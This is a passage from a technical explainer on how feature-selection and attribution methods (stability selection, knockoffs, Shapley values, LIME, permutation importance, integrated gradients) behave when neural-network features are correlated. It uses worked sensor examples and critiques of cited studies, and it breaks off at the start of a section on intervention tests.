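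The two assumptions justify the figure k/p. The first is that the irrelevant features are exchangeable, so the method treats them all alike. The second is that the method does no worse than random guessing. Correlation between features can make both false. An irrelevant neuron that is strongly correlated with a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than an irrelevant neuron that isn't, so the two aren't exchangeable.

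Meinshausen and Bühlmann call the second assumption "quite harmless", but Example B violates it. If we fit the lasso to the network's exact output with λ = 0.5 and 10,000 observations, it selects only the unused x3 in nearly every half-sample. The selection is almost perfectly stable because the lasso keeps making the same mistake. With k = 1, p = 3 and t = 0.9, the bound allows 0.42 false selections on average, but the actual number is 1.

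Stability selection works well against chance correlations. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took data on 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, and shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples. The lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes, whereas the first four genes chosen by stability selection were all unshuffled. But the shuffling also broke the correlations between the shuffled genes and the other six, so this test did not include irrelevant near-copies of relevant genes.

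Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, removed both assumptions by changing what the bound covers. They fit both halves of each split, and their bound limits the number of selected features that have a low probability of selection in a single fit. The bound is therefore valid in Example B, but x3 doesn't count as an error because it has a high probability of selection.

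#### Randomising the penalties

Meinshausen and Bühlmann's randomised lasso can correct the mistake in Example B. In each fit, it multiplies every feature's penalty by a random number. Suppose this multiplier is 1 or 2.5 with equal probability, and λ is small. By the weighted version of the irrepresentable condition, the lasso leaves out x3 if two-thirds of the sum of the multipliers for x1 and x2 is at most the multiplier for x3. This happens in three of the eight equally likely combinations. The lasso therefore selects the used inputs in 100% of fits and x3 in about 63%, so a cut-off of 0.9 correctly excludes x3, but a cut-off of 0.6 does not.

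Randomisation corrects the selection here because it disturbs the pattern that favoured x3, whereas drawing new half-samples leaves that pattern intact. The general proof still requires that no small set of features be close to linearly dependent.

### How near-copies can both miss the cut-off

Stability selection can also miss features that matter because of what statisticians call vote splitting. If two neurons are interchangeable and the lasso always selects exactly one of them, each is selected half the time on average, which is below the usual cut-offs.

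Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved in a simple case that nearly identical features can split the selections between them and rank below a weaker predictor. The label depends on an unobserved quantity Z and, slightly less strongly, on a measured feature x3. Two other features, x1 and x2, are nearly exact measurements of Z. As the data grow, the first two features to enter the lasso are x3 and either x1 or x2, with equal probability. The selection frequency of x3 therefore tends to 1 and the average frequencies of x1 and x2 tend to one half, although either of them would predict the label better than x3. Their simulation had ten measurements of Z instead of two, and many of the weaker features ranked above all ten.

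Each neuron's selection frequency averages one half across data sets, but it can be far from one half in a particular data set. All the half-samples come from the same observations, so a neuron that happens to fit those observations slightly better is selected in most of the half-samples. By a normal approximation, the first neuron's frequency is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two frequencies add up to 1. In 80% of data sets, neither neuron reaches a cut-off of 0.9. In the other 20%, one of them does and looks very stable, although a new data set would be just as likely to favour the other.

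The sensors in Example A aren't quite interchangeable, because the network uses only x1. With 100 observations and noise of standard deviation 3, a single lasso selects the wrong sensor first in about 30% of data sets. If we record the first sensor to enter in each half-sample and apply a cut-off of 0.9, then by the same approximation we select x2 in only 3.5% of data sets, x1 in 22.5% and neither in the remaining 74%. Stability selection prevents most of the false selections here, mainly because it selects neither sensor in most data sets.

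### Selecting clusters instead of features

One remedy is to count how often the lasso selects at least one member of a cluster. Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention this, and Faletto and Bien develop it. The lasso selects at least one of the two sensors close to 100% of the time, so their cluster easily passes. Faletto and Bien also show that Shah and Samworth's bound still holds with clusters in place of features.

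That bound covers only clusters with a low probability of selection, and a large cluster may have a high one even if every neuron in it is irrelevant. If a cluster contains 100 irrelevant neurons and each has an independent 1% chance of selection, at least one of them is selected in 63% of fits. In a tight cluster, the neurons' selections overlap much more than independent selections would, so the problem mostly affects loose clusters, like those that formed in BERT at a mean correlation of 0.3.

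Bühlmann and colleagues instead cluster the features before fitting a model, so that near-copies are selected or dropped together. They then select clusters in one of two ways. The first averages the features in each cluster and fits a lasso to the averages. The second keeps all the features and fits a group lasso with the clusters as groups, using the version that penalises the size of each group's combined prediction.

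Averaging helps when a cluster's members have similar effects. If all pairs within a cluster are equally correlated and the clusters are uncorrelated with one another, the coefficient of the average is the sum of the members' coefficients. Ten neurons with coefficients of 0.1, each too weak to detect alone, would give a coefficient of 1. But effects with opposite signs cancel. If a network output x1 − x2 for our two sensors, their average would have no correlation with the output, and the lasso would miss the cluster even though the network uses both sensors. The group lasso can still find this cluster if its penalty is weak enough.

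Selecting clusters makes the result more stable and reduces the risk of missing a used feature, but it doesn't tell us which members the network uses. In Example A, the average of the sensors explains 97.5% of the variance in the output, and it would explain the same share if the network copied x2 instead. If a selected cluster has ten neurons, the network could be using any of 1,023 combinations of them.

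Faletto and Bien offer ways to weight the members, for example by how often the lasso selected each one. These weights are meant to improve prediction. If the members are noisy measurements of one hidden quantity, the best weights are inversely proportional to their noise variances, regardless of which member a network reads.

### Knockoffs

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, a method that limits the share of selected features that are false selections. A selection is false if the feature is null, meaning that the label is independent of it given all the other candidate features. In the wear example, x1 is null because once we know x2, x1 tells us nothing more about wear. This test is stricter than checking whether a feature correlates with the label, since x1 does correlate with wear.

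The false discovery rate is the expected value of

(number of null features selected) / (number of features selected),

counted as 0 when nothing is selected. To keep it below a target such as 0.1, the researcher does the following:

1. Generate an artificial copy of every feature, called its knockoff, without looking at the label. The copies must have the swap property: exchanging any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. The copies therefore have the same correlations with one another as the originals do.
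2. Fit a lasso to the originals and copies together.
3. For each feature, compute W = |coefficient of the original| − |coefficient of the copy|.
4. Find the smallest positive cut-off T for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −T) / (number with W ≥ T) is at most the target, and select the features with W ≥ T.

This works because a null feature and its copy are interchangeable even when we know the label, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. We can therefore estimate the number of null features with W ≥ T by counting the features with W ≤ −T, though this estimate is usually somewhat too high. If 40 features lie above the cut-off and three lie below its negative, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40, which just meets a target of 0.1.

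The guarantee holds for any relation between the features and the label, including non-linear ones, and doesn't need the irrepresentable condition. In Example B, with the network's output as the label, x3 is null. The lasso can still give x3 a coefficient, but the copy of x3 can replace x1 and x2 just as well, so the lasso is equally likely to favour x3 or its copy.

The method requires the joint distribution of the features. For a neural network, a researcher can estimate this distribution from unlabelled text. The estimate may not need to be very accurate. In a simulation by Candès and colleagues, using a covariance matrix with a relative error of almost 100% reduced the method's power by about 20% and did not raise the false discovery rate above its target.

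The 1 in the formula has an awkward consequence for sparse probes. At a target of 0.1, the ratio can't meet the target unless at least ten features lie above the cut-off, so the method selects ten or more features or none. It could never return a five-neuron probe. (Leaving out the 1 removes this minimum, but the method then controls only a modified rate, which is more lenient for short lists.)

Candès and colleagues also describe a test for one feature at a time. It repeatedly replaces the feature's values with random ones drawn from its distribution given the other features, refits the model each time, and checks whether the real values give a larger coefficient than the random ones. In their comparison, the test was more powerful than knockoffs, but it took about three years of computing time, while knockoffs took six hours.

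#### Why knockoffs lose power when features are correlated

A feature passes only if it clearly does better than its copy, so the copy should resemble the original as little as possible. The swap property limits how different they can be. For standardised features with a normal distribution, if every feature has the same correlation with its own copy, that correlation must be at least

1 − 2 × (smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix).

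In Example A, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.05, so each sensor's correlation with its copy is at least 0.90. With 100 observations and noise of standard deviation 3, x1 has a larger covariance with the output than its copy in only about three-quarters of samples, compared with about 99% if the sensors were uncorrelated.

With many features, the smallest eigenvalue tends to be tiny, so this simple construction makes every copy nearly identical to its original. Candès and colleagues therefore prefer constructions that allow a different correlation for each feature, but no construction helps if the dependence is exact. All 768 neurons in a BERT layer satisfy one linear equation, so their copies must be identical to them and every W is zero. This result is correct for the hypothesis that knockoffs test. The other 767 neurons determine each neuron completely, so each one is null, however much the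 network depends on it.

Candès and colleagues also used clusters to handle near-copies. In a study of Crohn's disease with 377,749 genetic variants, they clustered the variants by correlation and tested one representative from each cluster. They made twice as many discoveries as the original study of the same data, but each discovery was a cluster and did not identify which variant mattered.

### Knockoffs applied to SAE latents

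Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to find latents related to sentiment in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The SAE had 32,768 latents for one layer. Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation and recorded their activations on 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. He then fitted a lasso-penalised logistic regression to the latents and their knockoff copies. At a target false discovery rate of 0.1, the method selected 129 of the 512 latents, about 25%.

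The copies came from a normal distribution with nearly the same means and covariances as the latents, so they are almost never exactly zero, while the latents often are. One of the highest-ranked latents was active on only 5% of the sentences, so it would be easy to tell from its copy without seeing the label. The swap property therefore doesn't hold exactly, and neither does the guarantee. It is encouraging that a normal approximation worked well in the study by Candès and colleagues for genetic variants, which take only the values 0, 1 and 2, but that study didn't test SAE latents.

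Enkhbayar draws some conclusions that the method doesn't support, even if the approximation is good:

- **At most 10% of the 129 are false.** The target limits the average share of false selections over many repetitions of the analysis. The share in this one list could be higher.
- **The other 75% of latents carry no signal.** Failing to pass the cut-off doesn't show that a latent is null, especially since the study used the simple construction that loses power when latents are correlated.
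- **Latents with strongly negative W are misleading.** Null features should have negative values about half the time, so chance alone would produce some of these.
- **The selected latents stand out clearly.** Their average W was 5.4 times the average size of W among the rest. But they were selected for having a large W, so a big difference was guaranteed.

The model may also not use a selected latent. Sentiment, like wear in the sensor example, is a label from outside the network, so the null hypothesis is not about what Pythia does. Enkhbayar acknowledges that a latent associated with the task may not be causally important and suggests combining knockoffs with interventions.

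As with the lasso, leaving out candidates can make the results misleading. A latent can be non-null given the other 511 because it is correlated with a predictive latent among the 32,256 that Enkhbayar dropped.

Using the network's output as the label would bring the null hypothesis much closer to the definition of use. If the candidate features completely determine the output, a feature is null when changing it does not change the output, as long as its new value occurs in the data together with the values of the other candidates. However, a set of 512 latents is unlikely to determine the output completely.

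### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

A researcher can also vary the method instead of the data, and trust the neurons that several methods select. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways to rank the neurons in a layer for properties such as part of speech. Three rank neurons by the weights of a classifier with a lasso, ridge or elastic-net penalty. "Probeless" uses the difference between a neuron's average activations for each class, and "IoU" measures how much a neuron's high activations overlap with the words that have the property. The last method fits a normal distribution to the activations and adds neurons one at a time.

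They looked for an alternative to classifier accuracy because classifiers using a good selection of neurons are only slightly more accurate than those using a random one. On a yes/no task with classes of equal size, classifiers using 100 randomly chosen BERT neurons identified parts of speech with an average accuracy of 0.92, while those using the best selection of 100 reached 0.98.

Their first measure of agreement is a method's average overlap with each of the other methods. The overlap between two methods is the number of top neurons they share divided by the number of distinct neurons across their two lists, so two lists of 50 that share 21 neurons have an overlap of 0.27. The second measure, NeuronVote, compares a method's list with a combined ranking that gives more weight to the neurons near the top of each list. These results are for parts of speech in BERT, and the agreement scores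 are averages over lists of 10, 30 and 50 neurons from three layers.

| Method | Accuracy, 30 neurons | Accuracy, 100 neurons | Average overlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic net | – | – | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Ridge | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Normal distribution | – | – | 0.086 | 0.169 |
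| Random choice | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

Every method agrees with the others more than a random choice does, so the rankings aren't arbitrary, but the agreement is modest. Only the closest pairs, such as Probeless and the elastic net at 66%, share over 60% of their top neurons, though Fan and colleagues report this overlap for the methods in general. Ridge has the highest accuracy but shares at most 29% of its neurons with any other method.

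Correlation probably explains some of the disagreement. Fan and colleagues describe the neurons in BERT's last layer as highly correlated. The lasso's NeuronVote score fell from 0.545 in the middle layer to 0.395 in the last, while the score for Probeless, which scores each neuron separately, fell only from 0.550 to 0.515.

They conclude that Probeless is the most reliable method because it agrees most with the others. This would follow if the methods made independent mistakes. Four methods that each had a 30% chance of putting an unused neuron first would all do so less than 1% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but could do so as often as 30% of the time if the mistakes had a common cause.

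Correlated features are one such common cause. The table shows how several methods score the inputs in Example B when fitted to the network's exact output.

| Method | Score of x1 and of x2 | Score of x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance with the output | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ridge, λ2 = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Elastic net, naive, λ1 = 0.1, λ2 = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Least squares | 1.00 | 0 |

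The first four methods all rank x3, the unused input, first. Only least squares gets the answer right, but because its top-ranked input differs from theirs, it would score lowest on a measure of agreement that compared only top-ranked inputs.

Fan and colleagues warn that a "lobby" of similar methods could distort the consensus. They also warn that a method which finds entirely different neurons would score badly, but they consider this second problem more theoretical than practical if the methods are diverse enough. The six methods use different formulas but the same recorded activations and labels. None of them tests how changing a neuron affects the network's output, so a neuron that closely tracks nouns could rank near the top of every list even if it affects none of BERT's predictions.

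## What attribution methods report when inputs are correlated

Attribution methods give each input or internal feature a share of the credit for an output. Unlike the selection methods discussed so far, most of them run the network on altered inputs or take its derivatives. To measure what x1 contributes, a method must also choose how to treat x2. Popular methods treat it differently, and in Example A some give credit to the unused sensor while others give it none.

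### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the network's output on one example minus its average output. Let v(S) be the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. Add the features one at a time in some order and record how much v changes when feature i joins. Its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

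φi = average of [v(features before i, and i) − v(features before i)].

The values add up to the whole payoff. With p features there are 2^p sets, so software usually works from a sample of them.

A network can't run with inputs missing, so calculating v(S) means filling in the features outside S. The interventional version draws them from their joint distribution, ignoring the values of the features in S. The conditional version, which some papers call observational, draws them from their joint distribution given those values.

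In Example A, suppose both sensors read 1, so the network outputs 1. Its average output is 0.

| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions differ only when x2 alone is known. The interventional version then draws x1 at random, and its average is 0. In the conditional version, a reading of 1 on the second sensor implies an expected reading of 0.95 on the first. There are two possible orders, so the conditional values are

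φ1 = ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.95) = 0.525
φ2 = ½(0.95 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.475.

The interventional values are 1 for the sensor the model uses and 0 for the one it doesn't. The conditional values give the unused sensor nearly half the credit because its reading helps predict the other sensor's.

The problem is worse in Example B. At x1 = x2 = 1 and x3 = 4/3, the interventional values are (1, 1, 0) and the conditional values are about (0.57, 0.57, 0.86), so the conditional method gives the most credit to x3, the one input the network does not use.

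### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version of Shapley values is the right one. In their example, which is similar to Example A, two binary inputs always agree and the function copies the first. Conditional values split the credit equally between the inputs, although the function uses only the first. They also explain that the original paper on SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, defined the values conditionally but approximated them by treating the features as independent, which produces the interventional values. Later attempts to improve the approximation therefore moved away from the values that Janzing and colleagues consider correct.

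Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same problem in a lasso model of diabetes progression. The lasso had kept three of ten features, but conditional Shapley values also gave credit to the other seven. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such values that a model relies on a protected attribute.

They also show that the conditional version is hard to estimate. The obvious estimate averages the outputs of training examples that share the known values, but with continuous measurements, usually no other example has exactly the same reading. Knowing any one feature then identifies the example, so every feature gets equal credit. In Example A, each feature would get 0.5, and an unrelated sensor on another machine would get as much credit as each of the other two. Averaging over examples with nearby readings helps, but the results then depend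 on how close the readings have to be.

Chen and colleagues defend both versions, calling the interventional one "true to the model" and the conditional one "true to the data". They tested each on a task that suited it. For the interventional version, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values. The predicted risk fell far more when they followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the conditional one. For the conditional version, they took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the interventional one did.

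An elastic net with interventional values did about as well on the genes as the lasso with conditional values. The elastic net's penalty shares credit among correlated genes, while with the lasso the attribution method does this. The elastic net took seconds to fit, and the conditional calculation took six hours.

"True to the data" is easy to misread, though. In the wear example, only x2 generates the label and the network outputs x1. The conditional values are still 0.525 for x1 and 0.475 for x2, so x1 gets slightly more credit even though it has no effect on wear. These values measure how much information each input carries about the network's output. They don't identify which feature the network uses or which one generates the label.

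The dispute continues. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that Shapley values fail to serve their purpose in general, with either version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between versions as a controversy, though it swaps the two versions' supporters.

#### The objection about unrealistic inputs

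The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on how the network behaves on inputs that never occur. With x1 fixed at 1 and x2 drawn at random, the gap between the sensors is more than three times its usual standard deviation in about 55% of draws. This does no harm in Example A. But suppose the network also adds 10 to its output whenever the second reading is more than 1 above the first, which happens on fewer than one in 1,000 natural inputs. When both sensors read 1, the output is still 1, but the interventional values become −1.39 for x1 and 2.38 for x2, while the conditional values barely change.

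Janzing and colleagues answer this kind of objection by distinguishing a quantity in the world from the number fed into the algorithm. Even if the two temperatures can't differ much, we can feed the network any pair of numbers, and its output for that pair is a fact about the network. This shows that the query is meaningful, but not that the answer is relevant. By the definition in the first section, the altered network does use x2, so x2 deserves some credit. But the size of that credit comes almost entirely from situations that hardly ever arise, so it would mislead someone interested in how the network ordinarily operates.

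*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead considers interventions on the real-world quantities. If a shared temperature drives both sensors, changing one reading does not change the other, and the values for Example A are (1, 0). If the second reading drove the first, changing x2 would also change x1, and the values would be (0.525, 0.475). For neurons in successive layers, the corresponding choice is between direct and total effects.

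### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME as a way to explain individual predictions of any classifier. LIME makes many altered copies of an example, runs the classifier on them, and fits a linear surrogate to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. For images, the features are patches that are either present or absent. The surrogate is sparse because it may use at most K features (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, 2023).

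Fitting locally helps with non-linear networks. For the network that outputs the square of x1, LIME would find a slope of about 2 around x1 = 1, while a linear surrogate fitted to all the data finds no slope. The textbook warns that the local fit can still differ greatly from the network, and that each example needs a separate fit.

LIME can have the same selection problem as the lasso, depending on how it alters the inputs. In Example B with K = 1, if the altered copies preserve the natural correlations, the best single feature is again the unused x3. If LIME changes each input independently, x3 has no relation to the output, and x1 and x2 tie for the best single feature, so the explanation includes one used input and omits the other. Independent changes also produce combinations that never occur, so researchers using LIME face the same choice as those using Shapley values. LIME aims to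 find the best sparse linear description of the network near one example, and that description depends on which altered copies the researcher generates.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance describes a whole data set instead of one example. The researcher shuffles one feature's values across the observations, reruns the trained model without refitting it, and measures how much the error rises:

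importance of j = average of [error with feature j shuffled − error with the original data].

Permutation importance is meant to measure how much the model's accuracy depends on a feature. Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected importance of a standardised feature is 2·bj², where bj is its coefficient, however strongly the features are correlated. In Example A, with the network's own output as the label, x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 0.

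If we measure error in predicting wear, x1 scores 1.9 and x2 still scores 0, which correctly describes the network even though only x2 affects wear. But with this label, a feature the network uses can also score zero. If the network adds an input unrelated to the label to its output, shuffling that input replaces irrelevant variation with more of the same, and the average error doesn't change. Using the network's output as the label avoids this, because the original error is then zero and any change in the output raises it.

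Shuffling also creates unrealistic combinations of feature values. In one of Hooker and Mentch's examples, a medical model includes both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling produces pregnant men. To test the effect on flexible models, they simulated ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, and trained random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 observations. Both kinds of model ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true coefficient, and often above one whose coefficient was 20% larger. Linear models ranked the features correctly.

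A simpler simulation shows why. The label was x1 plus a little noise, and x2 was irrelevant but strongly correlated with x1. The forest's predictions depended almost entirely on x1 where there were training data, but on both features away from the data, because there were no examples there to separate the features' effects. Shuffling moves many observations into the regions without data.

Hooker and Mentch call such scores misleading, and they are right if the scores are meant to estimate what generates the label. But the scores accurately describe the forest, because its predictions do change when x2 changes far from the data. Like Hooker and Mentch, *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) treats extrapolation as an error to remove, and it proposes knockoffs and conditional alternatives to shuffling.

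One alternative to shuffling x1 freely is to replace it with a random draw from its distribution given x2. In Example A, this lowers x1's importance from 2 to 0.195, because x2 limits how far the new value can be from the old one. The unused x2 still scores 0, so this method avoids the main fault of conditional Shapley values. But if x2 exactly determined x1, x1 would score 0 too, even though the network uses it. Another alternative is to remove a feature and retrain the model. This shows whether the other features can replace it, which depends on the data and the training method rather than on the original network.

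### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient lists the slope of the output with respect to each input at one example. In Example A it is (1, 0) everywhere. Computing it doesn't use the distribution of inputs, so correlation cannot affect it. However, it measures the effect of very small changes, so it can miss the effect of larger ones. If a network's output levels off at high temperatures, the slope for a very hot machine is close to zero, even though the output would fall a long way if the reading dropped to normal.

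Integrated gradients address this by adding up slopes between a reference input, called the baseline, and the example. For an example x and a baseline x′, the credit of input i is

(xi − x′i) × the average slope for input i along the straight line from x′ to x.

The credits add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, and an unused input always gets zero. With a baseline of (0, 0), the sensors in Example A get (1, 0) when both read 1. The network that adds 10 when the sensors disagree gives the same credits, because the two readings are equal at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. In this case the credits reflect what the function computes, and the method evaluates only realistic inputs. A different baseline could make the line pass through inputs where the sensors disagree and the network adds 10.

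An input's credit can depend on the baseline. For the network that squares x1, the credit of x1 when x1 = 1 is 1 with a baseline of 0 but 0 with a baseline of −1, because the network's output is the same at −1 and 1. The credit therefore measures the change in output from one particular baseline, and a credit of zero doesn't show that the network ignores the input.

Attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the example. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an example of (5, 1). The second input is always the smaller along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients give it all the credit. Baseline Shapley values, which switch inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and average over the possible orders, give each input 0.5. Neither answer is obviously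 wrong. The paper gives the Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5, which doesn't follow from its formula.

The table compares the methods on both examples. For methods that explain a single case, the inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1, 4/3). The permutation scores use the network's output as the label.

| Method | What it measures | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley | Effect of setting inputs, averaged over the usual values of the rest | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
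| Conditional Shapley | What each input reveals about the output | (0.525, 0.475) | (0.57, 0.57, 0.86) |
| Permutation importance | Rise in error when an input is shuffled | (2, 0) | (2, 2, 0) |
| Conditional permutation | Rise in error when an input is redrawn given the rest | (0.195, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| Gradient | Effect of a very small change | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | Change from the baseline along a straight line | (1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

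### The Attribution Impossibility

All of these methods describe one trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens to a ranking of features when someone trains the model again. They want a ranking to have three properties:

- **Faithful:** if a model gives feature j more importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained model.
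- **Complete:** the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair.

They prove that no ranking has all three if two of the retrained models disagree about some pair of features. The proof takes four lines:

1. Suppose model f gives j more importance than k, and model f′ gives k more than j.
2. A complete ranking must order the pair. Say it puts j above k.
3. A stable ranking must also put j above k for f′.
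4. But a ranking that is faithful to f′ must put k above j, which is a contradiction.

The proof is correct and follows almost immediately once the models disagree about the order of the features, so its relevance depends on how often they disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that disagreement is inevitable when correlated features play symmetric roles in the data and training is random. Correlation alone isn't enough to cause it. In a set of loan data, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but the models always ranked them in the same order because age mattered about three times as much.

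#### The survey of 77 data sets

To measure how common disagreement is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed. They ranked features by average absolute SHAP value and looked at pairs of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. A pair counted as unstable if more than 10% of the models ranked its two features in the less common order. Of the 77 data sets, 71 had such correlated pairs, and 52 (68% of the 77) had at least one unstable pair.

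The survey shows that unstable pairs are common, but 68% isn't a safe lower bound on the share of unstable data sets. The paper calls this figure conservative because testing with 20 models often misses a pair whose true rate is 10%. (It gives the chance of detecting such a pair as 32% in some places and 60% in another, but its own table supports 32%.) However, a data set counts as unstable if any one of its pairs does, which raises the figure. According to the same table, a pair with a true rate of only 5% crosses the threshold by chance 7.5% of the time. With 20 such pairs, if they were independent, the chance of at least one crossing would be 79%. The share of unstable data sets rose from 35% among those with fewer than 20 features to 93% among the rest, and some of that rise may come from having more pairs to test.

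In a breast cancer data set, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped at a rate of 48% across 50 tree models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Neural networks were less stable than trees, with 87% of all feature pairs unstable across 20 networks. When the researchers repeated only the SHAP calculation, which involves random sampling, on one fixed network, 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the disagreement came from real differences between the networks.

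#### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, DASH, is to train many models, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie when the averages are too close to separate. In simulations with correlations of 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 25 models cut the rate of flips within correlated groups from 16–19% to 3–4%.

Convergence can be slow on real data. For the two tumour measurements, the flip rate was 45% with single models, 30% with averages of 25 models, and zero with averages of 50. There were only 50 models to draw from, so any average of 50 different models is the same, and the zero is probably not evidence of stability. This pair needs about 120 models under the paper's formula.

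Averaging over retrained networks also changes what the attributions describe, from a single network to the training procedure. If half of the networks copy the first sensor and half copy the second, the two sensors have equal average attributions, even though each network uses only one of them.

The theorem allows a faithful and complete ranking of features for one fixed network if the researcher gives up stability across retrained models. In Example A, ranking x1 above x2 meets this standard, and it remains correct for that network even if another network trained on the same data uses x2 instead. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns the set of comparable models rather than a single deployed model.

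#### The claim about the lasso

The paper also states that the lasso keeps exactly one feature from each correlated group, at any correlation above zero, so that the ratio between the largest importance and the others is infinite. This is wrong. Suppose y = x1 + x2, the features are standardised with a correlation of 0.5, and the lasso has the same objective as before, with λ1 = 0.1. Each feature has a covariance of 1.5 with y. If both coefficients are positive, the optimality conditions are

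b1 + 0.5·b2 = 1.5 − 0.1
0.5·b1 + b2 = 1.5 − 0.1.

The solution is b1 = b2 = 1.4/1.5, or about 0.93, so the lasso keeps both features and the ratio is 1. Even at a correlation of 0.95, both coefficients would be about 0.95. The lasso tends to keep only one feature when a second adds little to the fit, as in Example A, but correlation alone doesn't make it drop a feature that the output depends on. This error does not affect the four-line proof, which requires only two models that disagree.

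### Credits that add up

Another impossibility result applies to a single fixed model, and it does not require correlated inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties. Completeness here means that the credits add up to the output minus its average over some baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. (Caraker and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which is a mistake.)

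The theorem is about inferring a model's behaviour near one example from such a credit. For any two local behaviours, such as "the output rises with this input" and "the output stays flat", a rich enough class of models contains a model with each behaviour in which the input receives exactly the same credit. Reasonably large neural networks are rich enough. Any rule for inferring the behaviour from the credit alone therefore does no better than guessing in the worst case.

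For example, the network that squares x1 has an average output of 1, so at x1 = 1 the interventional Shapley value of x1 is 1 − 1 = 0. The value of x2 is also 0, although the output depends only on x1 and raising x1 slightly would increase it at a rate of 2. At x1 = −2 the Shapley value of x1 is 4 − 1 = 3, but raising x1 slightly would lower the output. Interventional Shapley values compare the output with an average over inputs that may be far from the current one, so they need not reflect how the output responds to small changes.

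Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since worst cases might be rare. For a family of simple polynomials with random coefficients, they proved that the credit and the slope have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight real data sets and checked whether attributions could predict the effect of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

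Interventional Shapley values and integrated gradients can still help find used features, because they give an unused input zero credit on every example. A non-zero credit, if computed exactly, therefore means that the network uses the input somewhere. Zero credit on a single example doesn't prove that the input is unused, as the squaring network shows, but looking at more examples can help. In that network, the absolute interventional credit averaged over all readings is 0.97 for x1 and 0 for x2. Conditional Shapley values support neither inference when inputs are correlated.

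*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that separate credits for each feature cannot represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it gives credit to groups instead. For the two sensors in Example A, both versions of Shapley values would give the group a credit of 1, but that credit doesn't show which sensor the network uses.

To answer a specific question about a model's behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times on inputs chosen for that question. In the squaring network, raising x1 from 0.9 to 1.1 with x2 held at 1 raises the output from 0.81 to 1.21. Moving x2 over the same range with x1 held at 1 does not change the output.

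## Testing use by changing the features

A researcher can test whether a network uses a neuron or a latent by running the network up to the chosen layer, overwriting one or more activations, and letting the later layers compute the output from the altered values. If the output changes, the network uses something in the overwritten activations. But almost any large change to a layer affects the output to some extent, so each test needs a comparison that shows how much of the effect is due to the chosen features.

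### Four ways to change a feature

The simplest change is to set a feature to a constant, either zero or its average over many inputs. Zero is a natural choice for an SAE latent, which is zero on most inputs. But zero is far outside the range of a neuron that normally stays between 55 and 65, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that zeroing may produce such unusual activations. For comparison, the same change is made to an equal number of random features from the same layer. These should be about as active as the tested ones, because zeroing a latent that is already zero has no effect.

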